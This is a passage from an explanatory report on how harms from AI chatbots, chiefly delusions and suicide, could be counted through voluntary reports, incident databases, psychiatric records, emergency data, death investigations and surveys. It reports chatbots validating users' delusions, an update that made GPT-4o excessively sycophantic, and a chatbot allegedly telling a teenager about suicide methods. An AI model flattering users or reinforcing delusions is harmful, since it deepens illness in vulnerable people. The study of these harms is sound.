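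Suppose a television programme now features families whose relatives became delusional while using Chatbot A, and 30 more reports of delusions arrive. Chatbot A then has 60 delusion reports among 230, or 26%, and its PRR rises from 3.0 to about 5.2, although the risk to its users has not changed. The new reports may all be true, since the families may have known about the delusions for months and only learned from the programme that they could report them. But the programme did not prompt the families of people who use other chatbots, so the comparison is now unfair.

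Publicity can increase reports of harm, an effect pharmacovigilance researchers call notoriety bias. In 2017 New Zealand's drug-funding agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Officials maintained that the new version was pharmaceutically identical to the old. In the five months before any news coverage, the national database received an average of six reports a month about the new version. During three months with newspaper coverage, it received about 26 a month. In the four months with television coverage, it received 79 a month, and reports of suicidal thoughts rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

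MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people feel side effects because they expect them. But their data consist only of reports, so they cannot distinguish people who felt worse after watching the news from people who already felt bad and now had something to blame. Reports of dizziness, which the television items had not mentioned, also rose, from 0.2 to 7 a month. An analyst therefore could not remove the effect of publicity by excluding only the symptoms mentioned on television.

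### How many harms go unreported

Most drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many appeared in a reporting system. The median share missing was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions. Doctors do not reliably report even life-threatening reactions. Over six years, Canada's reporting programme received only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin peel away, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

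The number of reports is a poor guide to the total number of cases, because the share of cases that go unreported varies widely. If 94% go unreported, each report stands for about 17 cases. But in the middle half of the 37 studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, or from about six cases per report to 50. Nobody has measured this share for chatbots.

Under-reporting does not distort the PRR if it affects all products and harms equally. If only a tenth of the reports in the invented database had arrived, Chatbot A would have three delusion reports among 20, the others would have four among 80, and the ratio would still be 3.0. The ratio is distorted when people report some products or harms more readily than others. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* warns that people may be quicker to report suicidality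 than less conspicuous events.

Many patients do not report adverse drug reactions because they do not know that they can or find the process confusing, according to a review of 21 studies described in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*. The same is probably true of reporting harm from chatbots. Several websites accept such reports, but most people have never heard of these sites, as the computer scientist Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*.

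### The Human Line Project reports

The closest thing to a Yellow Card scheme for chatbots is a web form run by the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group for people affected by chatbot use. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of the 237 responses the form received between August 2025 and February 2026, excluding duplicates, empty responses and those with too little detail. Users wrote 95 of the 185 about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90.

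Two clinicians coded each account, and a third settled disagreements. They found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts (55%). In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones, and the most frequent theme was that the AI was conscious. Four accounts, all second-hand, described a death by suicide, and only eight described a recovery.

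The coding was less certain than these counts suggest. Before the third clinician stepped in, the two raters agreed about delusions in 71% of accounts. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was a moderate 0.52 for delusions and 1.0 for deaths by suicide, but only 0.35 for whether the person was having a first episode of mental illness. Trained clinicians could not reliably tell from a few paragraphs whether an illness was new, which an assessor needs to know before considering whether a chatbot started it.

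Relatives and friends described loss of insight, meaning that the person did not recognize the beliefs as a sign of illness, in 60% of their accounts, compared with 22% of users' own accounts. They described isolation in 84% of their accounts, compared with 31% of users' accounts. These percentages are calculated from the published totals and differences. Relatives and friends may notice these things more easily, or may write in only about severe cases. The form may also have influenced the answers, since it included direct questions about isolation and about whether the person had called the AI conscious.

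Most of the 86 people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, and that chatbot use was also growing. A third explanation is that the form opened in August 2025, and people are more likely to report recent events. If the form had existed since 2023 and had recorded model versions, researchers might have been able to distinguish between these explanations.

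Morrin and colleagues rightly present the study as preliminary signal detection, without claiming to estimate prevalence or show causation. The accounts establish a recognizable pattern of heavy use, grandiose beliefs and a chatbot that agrees with them, which gives other researchers something specific to look for.

### Cases in the news

Journalists also collect cases, though not systematically. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles describing 36 separate cases. The researchers searched Google News in English and French for stories linking a psychiatric crisis to a chatbot, and screened the first 100 results of each search. Although the search went back to November 2022, all 71 articles dated from September 2025 to January 2026.

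Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 (57%) reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalization. The abstract describes the 61 as cases, but there were only 36 cases, so several articles must have covered the same death. In the Human Line Project accounts, four of 185 people (2%) had died by suicide. The percentages differ because journalists cover a death that leads to a lawsuit but usually don't cover a man who loses his job after months of talking to ChatGPT, so the gap is not evidence about the risk of chatbots.

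News coverage also changes who seems to be at risk. Minors appeared in 21 of the 71 articles, but in only 13 of the 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project. Among articles with a coded severity, 19 of the 21 about minors involved a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. This could mislead readers into thinking chatbots are far deadlier for minors, when editors may just be less likely to cover cases in which a minor survives.

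Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 coded articles, while police or medical records were the main evidence in one. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned an alternative explanation. Chung and colleagues did not check any case against outside records because they were studying how the media report these harms.

### Incident databases

Two public databases collect reports of harm from all kinds of AI. One is the AI Incident Database. Volunteers send it news articles, legal filings and other documents, and human editors decide whether each describes an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. By spring 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The database depends heavily on a small group of enthusiasts, since 123 named contributors had sent 84% of all submissions.

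The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software gathers clusters of related news articles, and a language model sorts them into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It is larger partly because it contains more duplicates. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries, and coverage of a suicide can continue for years if the family sues.

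A search of the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it returned 77 matches for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left three cases, involving four people. The same search of the AI Incident Database returned 12 matches. Six described individual people, three were safety tests, and three were broader stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The number of entries in either database is therefore a poor estimate of the number of people harmed.

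A harm has to pass six stages to be entered in the database. Someone must notice it, attribute it to AI, keep a record and tell a journalist or contributor. The people who run the database must then find the report and accept that it falls within scope. If half of the harms reaching each stage passed it (an invented figure), fewer than 2% of all harms would be entered.

Neither database has assessors like the Yellow Card scheme's, or a regulator to act on their findings. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) traced what followed the death of a 16-year-old whom ChatGPT had allegedly told about suicide methods. The death appears in both databases. His parents sued OpenAI, but the records contain no ruling. Another OECD record describes changes that OpenAI announced to ChatGPT, including reminders to take breaks. It is filed under a study in which testers posed as vulnerable adolescents, although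 the underlying article presents the changes as a response to wider criticism. These records are useful for finding cases and following lawsuits, but they don't show whether reporting a harm led anyone to fix it.

### What a chatbot report should contain

The Human Line Project's form for relatives had 13 items. It covered the product, the person's age and the type of harm, but had no question about the model version, the hours of use or any earlier illness. The last gap probably explains why coders found a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 55% of first-hand accounts but only 9% of second-hand ones. A better form would include at least these items:

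| Item | What an assessor could learn from it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | Whether reports rise after an update | The company, from the date of the chats |
| Dates of first use, heavy use and first symptoms | Whether the illness came before the heavy use | User or relative, checked against the account |
| Hours or messages per day | Whether use rose before the symptoms or after them | The account history |
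| Earlier illness, medication, drug use and sleep | What else could explain the episode | Clinician, or the user |
| Log excerpt, including the messages before and after | Who first raised the belief, and how the chatbot replied | User, or a relative with access |
| Diagnosis, and who made it | Whether the event meets the case definition | Clinician |

The model version serves the same purpose as the batch number in a vaccine report. Most users will not know it, so the form should ask for the date and time of the conversation and let the company add the version.

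Excerpts from chat logs can mislead because the reporter chooses them. A grieving parent will naturally choose the most shocking messages, and a user who still believes the delusion may choose the ones that seem to confirm it. It would help to ask for a fixed number of messages before and after each excerpt, and to ask the reporter to save the whole conversation in case an assessor needs it. The form should also ask for enough detail to recognize duplicates, because a mother, a psychiatrist and a journalist might all report the same case.

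Asking for all this makes the form long, which will put people off, especially in a crisis. It would be sensible to require only the product, the approximate date, what happened and a way to contact the reporter, and to ask for the rest later. Even a report with only these details could contribute to a count.

### Who should send the reports

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues studied reporting systems for drugs, aviation, cars and cybersecurity to design one for AI. They recommend requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and others report anything else voluntarily. They worry that broader requirements would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. They would also extend existing reporting systems where possible instead of building new ones. Reiter also wants companies to be required to report safety problems,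 and governments to make reporting easy for users.

Company reports alone would miss much of the important information about harm. OpenAI can see that a user wrote about suicide, but usually cannot see whether he went to hospital the next day. His family and psychiatrist can find that out, but they may never have seen the conversation. A reporting scheme therefore needs reports from companies, families and clinicians, and a way to link those about the same person.

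People who report harm also need protection. Gailmard and colleagues describe the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, which offers pilots who report safety problems some immunity from penalties. A therapist who had recommended a chatbot to a patient might want similar protection. Companies have an even stronger reason to keep quiet, since a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Shielding them completely would be hard to justify to a family seeking compensation, so any protection should cover the act of reporting but not liability for the harm.

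The practical obstacles to using an existing scheme for chatbots look modest. The Yellow Card scheme already covers e-cigarettes and medical devices, including apps and AI, according to MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme*. The FDA's new database is also due to include reports about vaping products. General-purpose chatbots are not sold as medical devices, but the inclusion of e-cigarettes shows that a reporting scheme can cover consumer products that people do not buy as treatments.

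### Where reporting fits chatbots badly

Spontaneous reporting relies on someone noticing a problem and suspecting the product. A patient with a rash can do both, but someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a cosmic secret may see no problem, and may trust the chatbot more than their worried relatives. Some users report after they recover, but those who stay ill or die depend on others to report for them. Relatives cannot report what they do not know about, and many young people tell nobody when they ask a chatbot for mental health advice.

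Clinicians could fill some of this gap, but psychiatric assessments do not yet routinely include questions about chatbots, so Au Yeung and colleagues proposed a "technological history". A doctor who does not ask will record a first psychosis and have no reason to report it as a possible chatbot harm. If doctors start asking, reports will rise even if harm does not, much as they rise after a television programme.

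Collecting reports works best for sudden, unusual harms that soon follow the exposure, such as a severe allergic reaction to penicillin. Depression is common, and when it develops over a year of heavy chatbot use, neither the user nor the doctor has much reason to suspect the chatbot.

Delusions about chatbots pose the opposite problem, because patients name the suspected product when they describe their symptoms. Families and doctors will notice the connection even when the illness would have developed anyway and AI is only its theme. They may miss a chatbot's role when it has spent months encouraging a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him. Reports are therefore likely to include too many AI-themed delusions and too few of the other delusions that a chatbot might worsen.

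## Finding cases in health records, surveys and death investigations

In *active surveillance*, investigators look for cases themselves instead of waiting for reports, for example by reading hospital records or phoning clinics every week. This costs more, but it can find people who would never have filled in a form.

Two teams have published studies in which they searched psychiatric notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and then read the notes that matched.

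### Two searches of psychiatric records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, of Aarhus University in Denmark, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients who used one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They scanned more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings supplied by ChatGPT, such as "ChatGBT" (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

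They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the 126 patients. Eleven of the 38 had delusions. In six cases the chatbot seemed to worsen suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm. Five patients used it to fixate on calories, which worsened their eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

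The threshold for harm was low. A patient could count as harmed if a chatbot featured in a delusion, or if the patient had asked a chatbot about suicide methods, regardless of how it replied.

Bergson and colleagues ran the other search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, after clinicians there noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. It covered 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers searched for AI keywords and discarded anyone without a diagnosis of psychosis, which left 73 patients. Three raters then read the notes, according to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. They classed 28 of these 73 patients as having AI psychosis,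 meaning that chatbot use had made their symptoms worse. That is about one in 7,700 of all the patients covered by the search.

The raters called the chatbot an *amplifier* in 18 of the 28 cases (64%), meaning it reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had. The chatbot was the object of the delusion in six cases. In three, it was a *catalyst* that seemed to set off symptoms in someone who had none before.

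The other 45 patients served as comparison groups. Seventeen had psychosis but used chatbots harmlessly, for instance to find recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The main difference, according to *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, was that 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who used chatbots harmlessly and 29% of those with delusions about AI. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger, but the groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric hospitalizations, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

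Most of these patients were in a first episode of psychosis, and the chatbot had usually worsened symptoms they already had. This is possible because psychosis often develops over weeks or months before anyone diagnoses it, and a chatbot could make it worse during that time. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in this early phase are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

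Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, points out that first-episode patients have longer intake interviews, so doctors may simply record their chatbot use more often. If that were the whole explanation, harmless use should also have turned up mainly in first-episode patients, and it didn't. This is weak evidence against it, though, because the harmless-use group was tiny and included only three first-episode patients. Doctors trying to explain a new illness also have more reason to record a month of strange chatbot conversations than harmless use, such as asking for a recipe.

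### Why the two results cannot be compared

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients searched | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Search terms | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings | AI keywords, including "AI" and "ChatGPT" |
| Harm counted | Any possible harm to mental health | Worse psychosis, in patients with that diagnosis |
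| Cases | 38 | 28 |
| Share of patients | 0.07% | 0.013% |

The Danish share is more than five times as high, but counting only the 11 patients with delusions lowers it to 0.02% and removes most of the gap.

The remaining difference could come from the mix of patients. A service that mainly treats severe illness will have more people with psychosis, and so more possible cases, than one that treats a lot of mild depression. Vanderbilt's search used broader terms and ran for ten more months, when more people were using chatbots, so it should have found a higher share of cases, but its share was still lower. Nobody can tell from these figures whether Danish patients were at greater risk.

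Both searches probably missed cases. The Danish search would have missed a note that a patient "talks to Replika all night", because the note contains neither search term. The Vanderbilt search excluded anyone whose depression or eating disorder got worse without psychosis. Neither search could find chatbot use that no one had recorded, and some of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with delusions about AI may have been heavy users whom nobody asked about their chatbot use.

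In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also says notes mentioning harmful use became more common partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. The counts may also include false cases, since some of these patients would have got worse even if they had not used a chatbot.

John Torous, who runs a digital psychiatry division in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came, according to Harvard University's *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026). His experience is consistent with the Vanderbilt result. If one patient in 7,700 is affected, a psychiatrist who sees 500 patients has about a 6% chance of seeing an affected patient. One clinician's impression that the harm is common or rare is therefore poor evidence of how common it is.

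Neither percentage measures the risk to chatbot users. Both divide the cases by all psychiatric patients, including those who have never used a chatbot, which makes the risk look too low. But psychiatric patients are more vulnerable than the average ChatGPT user, which makes it look too high. The calculation also misses users who become delusional but never see a psychiatrist. The 0.013% figure could therefore be an overestimate or an underestimate for users in general.

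### One question at intake

The simplest improvement would be to ask every new patient about chatbots. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, did this at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, between October 2025 and March 2026. The form asked first-time visitors whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, about mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) said yes.

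In the Danish records, only 126 of nearly 54,000 patients (0.2%) had a note that mentioned a chatbot. The German patients were a different group, people seeking psychotherapy, and were studied later, when chatbots were more popular. Even so, a difference of more than a hundredfold suggests that most chatbot use is not recorded in the notes unless staff ask about it.

Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 new patients in a year (all figures here are invented). Of these, 3,000 have used a chatbot, and chatbot use has made 30 of them worse.

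| | Staff do not ask | Staff ask everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Users identified | 100 | 2,700 |
| Harmed patients identified | 6 | 24 |
| Result | 6 of 10,000 patients, or 0.06% | 24 of 2,700 known users, or 0.9% |

The result is about 15 times higher, although the amount of harm has not changed. Part of the increase comes from finding more cases, and the rest from dividing by users instead of all patients. The clinic could now also compare users with non-users, although the two groups would differ in many other ways. It would need to record the date staff began asking, so that nobody later mistakes the jump for a real increase in harm.

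A narrowly worded question can miss cases. Daniel, the invented patient who believed that a chatbot had revealed a hidden law of physics, could truthfully tell the Essen clinic that he had never consulted one about mental health. It would be better to ask first about any regular chatbot use and then about its purpose. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives clinicians topics for such a conversation, including why patients use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily functioning.

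Some patients will not say whether they use chatbots. In Essen, 236 of 1,048 left the question blank. Diel and colleagues estimated from age, sex and diagnoses that about 29.5% of them also used chatbots, but this method cannot detect people who skipped the question because they were embarrassed about their use. Other patients may admit to using a chatbot without saying what they told it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, found this in some reported cases.

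Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians who assess a new psychosis, mania or marked change in behaviour to ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs, and to record the answers in a structured form that researchers can later combine. A tick box for chatbot use would let a hospital count users in minutes, without having to search notes for possible misspellings of "ChatGPT".

Several psychiatrists have started asking patients about chatbot use on their own initiative. Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at the University of Michigan, told Gavin in *AI and psychosis* that he now asks his patients with psychosis about chatbots, though he had not yet treated anyone whose illness a chatbot had triggered. Until such questions are routine, researchers have to rely on whatever clinicians have written in the notes. A project at South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation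 Trust, *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, will use anonymised records to measure how often the notes mention chatbots and identify which patients use them. It will also review the records of people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use started or worsened their symptoms.

### Emergency departments and the vaping outbreak

Psychiatric records are slow to search, and harm may be spreading in the meantime. *Syndromic surveillance* is faster because it monitors symptoms in near real time, before doctors confirm a diagnosis. Hospitals send health departments anonymised data on emergency visits, sometimes every hour, and epidemiologists check them daily for unusual patterns. They can search free text, such as a triage nurse's note, as well as the diagnosis, according to *A Cross-sectional Survey to Assess Awareness of Syndromic Surveillance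 by Clinicians*. In late 2023 the US national programme covered 78% of emergency departments (CDC, *NSSP Update*, 2023).

The 2019 outbreak of lung injuries from vaping is the most useful precedent. Doctors noticed respiratory failure in young adults and alerted health officials, who searched emergency records nationwide to measure the problem and find more patients. From August, officials gave states a shared case definition and data collection tools, and states reported cases weekly, as *Demographic, Product, and Substance-Use Characteristics of Hospitalized Patients* describes.

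Emergency visits related to vaping rose sharply in August 2019 and peaked in September. By mid-January 2020, states had reported 2,668 hospitalized patients, according to *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak*. Investigators learned by asking patients what they had vaped that 82% had used products containing THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. They came to suspect vitamin E acetate, an additive in illicit THC products. New cases declined as the public and regulators paid more attention to the additive, according to the review *E-Cigarette or Vaping Product Use-Associated Lung Injury*.

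Doctors discovered the outbreak, and the text searches showed how large it was. A similar thing happened in Connecticut in 2018, when people collapsed in a park after taking synthetic cannabinoids. Jones, Soto and colleagues (2020), in *Notes from the Field*, report that the state health department learned of the outbreak from the media and then used emergency department data to track its size. For chatbots, too, these systems would probably be better at measuring a problem that someone has already noticed than at finding a new one.

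Lung injuries from vaping were also easier to detect, because respiratory failure is unusual in a 24-year-old and gives doctors an obvious reason to ask what the patient has inhaled. Chatbot harms look like ordinary psychiatric emergencies. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old British girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. They learned about her chatbot use only when they confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. A nurse recording her symptoms on arrival would have had no reason to mention a chatbot.

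As of late 2026, US emergency data have no standard field for chatbot use, so it appears only if someone happens to write it down. Asking only patients with new psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts about chatbot use would be more practical than asking every patient, and it would give health departments figures within days instead of years. Even without a standard question, an unexpected rise in visits for psychosis could prompt doctors to start asking about chatbots.

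### Death investigations

Questions asked at intake miss many people who die by suicide because they were not in psychiatric care. Coroners and medical examiners, who investigate sudden and violent deaths, may have evidence that a psychiatrist never sees, including the contents of a phone.

In England and Wales, a coroner who finds a danger that could cause other deaths must report it to someone with the power to act, who normally has 56 days to respond. These *Prevention of Future Deaths* reports are usually public, so researchers can search them for the names of chatbots. In 2022 a coroner sent one to several social media companies after concluding that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old. The report came nearly five years after her death in 2017.

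A coroner's report can explain one death in detail, but counting these reports does not show how many deaths involved chatbots. Coroners write a report only when they see a danger that someone could reduce. They may also disagree about when a chatbot is relevant, and they will miss chatbot use if nobody unlocks the dead person's phone.

The US National Violent Death Reporting System is better suited to counting. State staff combine death certificates with reports from police and coroners or medical examiners. They code the circumstances of each suicide, such as a recent breakup or a known mental illness, and write a short account of what happened. The system appears to have no standard item for chatbot use. Researchers could search the written accounts, as the Danish team searched clinical notes, but they would find only what the original investigators chose to record.

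A yes-or-no item for chatbot use would not help much, because so many adults use chatbots. Recording whether the person had discussed suicide with a chatbot, and how the chatbot replied, would be more informative. The form would also need a separate answer for cases in which nobody examined the phone. Otherwise, researchers would count a locked phone as evidence that the person had not used a chatbot.

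These records would add deaths that the other sources miss, but slowly, because investigations take months and national data appear later still. Because they cover only deaths, they would not show how many people discussed suicide with a chatbot and survived, including any the chatbot talked out of it.

### National health surveys

Hospital and death records cover only people who went to a hospital or died. A national health survey also reaches people who are well, people who are ill but have never seen a doctor, and people who do not use chatbots. If the survey asks about both chatbot use and health, researchers can compare the health of users and non-users. If it repeats the questions each year, they can see whether any difference is growing.

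That combination is still missing, as Parikh and colleagues pointed out. Many polls ask only about use, and their wording varies. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* reports that one in three UK adults in one study had used generative AI for emotional support, and that an estimated 17% of US adults use it for mental health. Britons may use it more, but "emotional support" is also a broader phrase than "mental health".

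*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that some surveys suggest people who use chatbots more have worse mental health. Interviewing the same people again a year later would help to show whether the heavier use or the worse mental health came first.

The US National Health Interview Survey already asks adults about anxiety and depression every year, so it would need only a few more questions. It could ask how often people use chatbots, whether they use them for work, health advice, emotional support or companionship, and whether they have tried to cut down and failed. The last question would give a first estimate of dependence. The wording would have to stay the same from year to year. It changed slightly between the two surveys of young Americans by McBain and colleagues, so part of the rise they found might be due to the new wording.

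Surveys work well for common harms and badly for rare ones. If 20 in 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, as in the earlier invented example, a survey of 30,000 adults would include about six of them. Some of the six would be in hospital when the interviewer called, and others might be too suspicious to take part. A survey could track loneliness or dependence in the whole population, but even a doubling of psychosis among chatbot users would be very hard to detect.

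Larger samples of young adults would help a little. Gavin reports that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, use generative AI for mental health advice. Linking survey answers to later medical and death records would help more, because researchers would not need seriously ill people to answer a second questionnaire. The National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the US survey, already links many participants to death records. If it added chatbot questions in 2027, researchers could eventually compare deaths among participants according to the chatbot use they had reported.

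## Turning counts into rates and trends

Voluntary reports, hospital notes and coroners' files all yield counts of cases. A count can rise because each use of a chatbot has become more harmful, because people use chatbots more, or because they report more of the harm that happens. Two papers from 2026 try to separate these factors: *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha and colleagues, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham and colleagues. The factors multiply together:

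reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported

Suppose a register receives 100 reports of delusions in its first year and 300 in its second. Here are four ways that could happen (all figures are invented):

| | Users | Harms per million users | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 20 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year, if use tripled | 300 million | 20 | 5% | 300 |
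| Second year, if harm per user tripled | 100 million | 60 | 5% | 300 |
| Second year, if reporting tripled | 100 million | 20 | 15% | 300 |
| Second year, if all three changed | 300 million | 10 | 10% | 300 |

In the last row, each user's risk has halved, but reports have tripled because there are three times as many users and they report twice as large a share of the harm. Someone who knows only the number of reports cannot tell which row describes what happened.

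Companies log how much people use their products, so use is the easiest of the three to measure. Harm per use is harder, partly because some people in any count would have become ill without a chatbot.

### Suicides that would happen anyway

Suicide is a good example to start with because most countries keep some record of deaths, which few do for delusions. WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. The rate was 8.9 per 100,000, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). Statisticians adjusted this rate to a standard mix of ages so that they could compare countries with younger and older populations.

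At a rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, some 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in February 2026 would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, which raises the expected number to about 107,000 a year, or roughly 2,050 a week. CTV News reported that an earlier figure of one billion also covered OpenAI's programming tool Codex, so the 1.2 billion may include people who use only OpenAI's other products.

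These users are not a random sample of the world's population. Young children rarely use ChatGPT and very rarely die by suicide, so leaving out everyone under 13, roughly a fifth of the world's people, would raise the rate to about 11.5 per 100,000. The rate also varies by region. In 2021 it ranged from 6.6 in South America to 11.1 in Europe, according to Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021*. Among 1.2 billion users, those rates would mean about 79,000 and 133,000 suicides a year. Users may also be more distressed than other people in their region, or richer and better educated. The official rates are themselves partly estimated, because only 86 of the 183 countries covered have death records good enough to use directly, according to WHO.

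So a large number of suicides among ChatGPT users does not show that ChatGPT caused them. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, the background rate predicts that about 100 people who used it in the week of their death would die by suicide every eight hours.

It does not show that the product is safe either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 2%, it would cause about 2,100 extra deaths a year, too few to detect given the uncertainty about the background rate. ChatGPT could also cause 2,000 suicides while preventing 3,000 others, which would make the total lower than expected.

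To detect an effect, researchers would need the actual number of suicides among users and the rate among similar people who do not use chatbots. Nobody has published the number of suicides among users, and OpenAI may not know it, because when someone dies the company may see only that the account is no longer used. Researchers also cannot use the background rate to determine whether a chatbot encouraged a particular teenager to kill himself, because that depends largely on what it wrote to him.

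### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

A chatbot company can see what its users type but not which of them die. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave the share of weekly users whose conversations showed signs of each of three problems. Platformer converted these percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column below applies the same percentages to 1.2 billion users, assuming the percentages have not changed.

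| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

OpenAI does not appear to have updated these percentages since, but it released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

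To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. A detection system then flagged matching conversations in real traffic. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, as with a loose case definition.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 240 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, that adds 500 people. OpenAI would then report 740 per million, or 0.07%, although the true share is 0.03% and two-thirds of the flagged users show no such signs. The published figure could also be too low if the system misses most real cases. OpenAI did not publish the system's error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the estimate. It did publish how often clinicians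 agreed with each other (71% to 77%), but they were judging ChatGPT's replies, not the mental state of its users.

The percentages also cover only one week. Over a year, the share of users who show suicidal signs could range from 0.15%, if the same people show them every week, to 7.8%, if different people do each week. Adding the three percentages together would count some users more than once.

Comparing years will also be difficult. OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" as it refines its methods, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. If it reported next year that suicidal signs had fallen to 0.10%, the cause could be fewer suicidal users or just a stricter definition. Running the new system on a sample of the old conversations would help show which.

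No psychiatrist examined the flagged users, so they are at best possible cases, not confirmed ones. The cause of their signs is also unknown. A man who tells ChatGPT at three in the morning that he wants to die may have felt that way for years, and may be using a chatbot because nobody else is awake. OpenAI would count him once whether the conversation made him worse or helped him get through the night.

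Most flagged users do not attempt suicide in that week. There may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. At 20 attempts per death, 1.2 billion people would make about 2.1 million attempts a year, or 41,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI's percentage implies that more than 40 times as many users show signs of suicidal planning each week.

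Unlike the other two signs, emotional attachment to ChatGPT has a background rate of zero, because nobody can have it without using ChatGPT. But the harm that comes with it may have a background rate. The sign in OpenAI's guide is attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and someone who lost touch with friends before using ChatGPT might look the same as someone who dropped them for the chatbot.

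### Estimating harm and exposure separately

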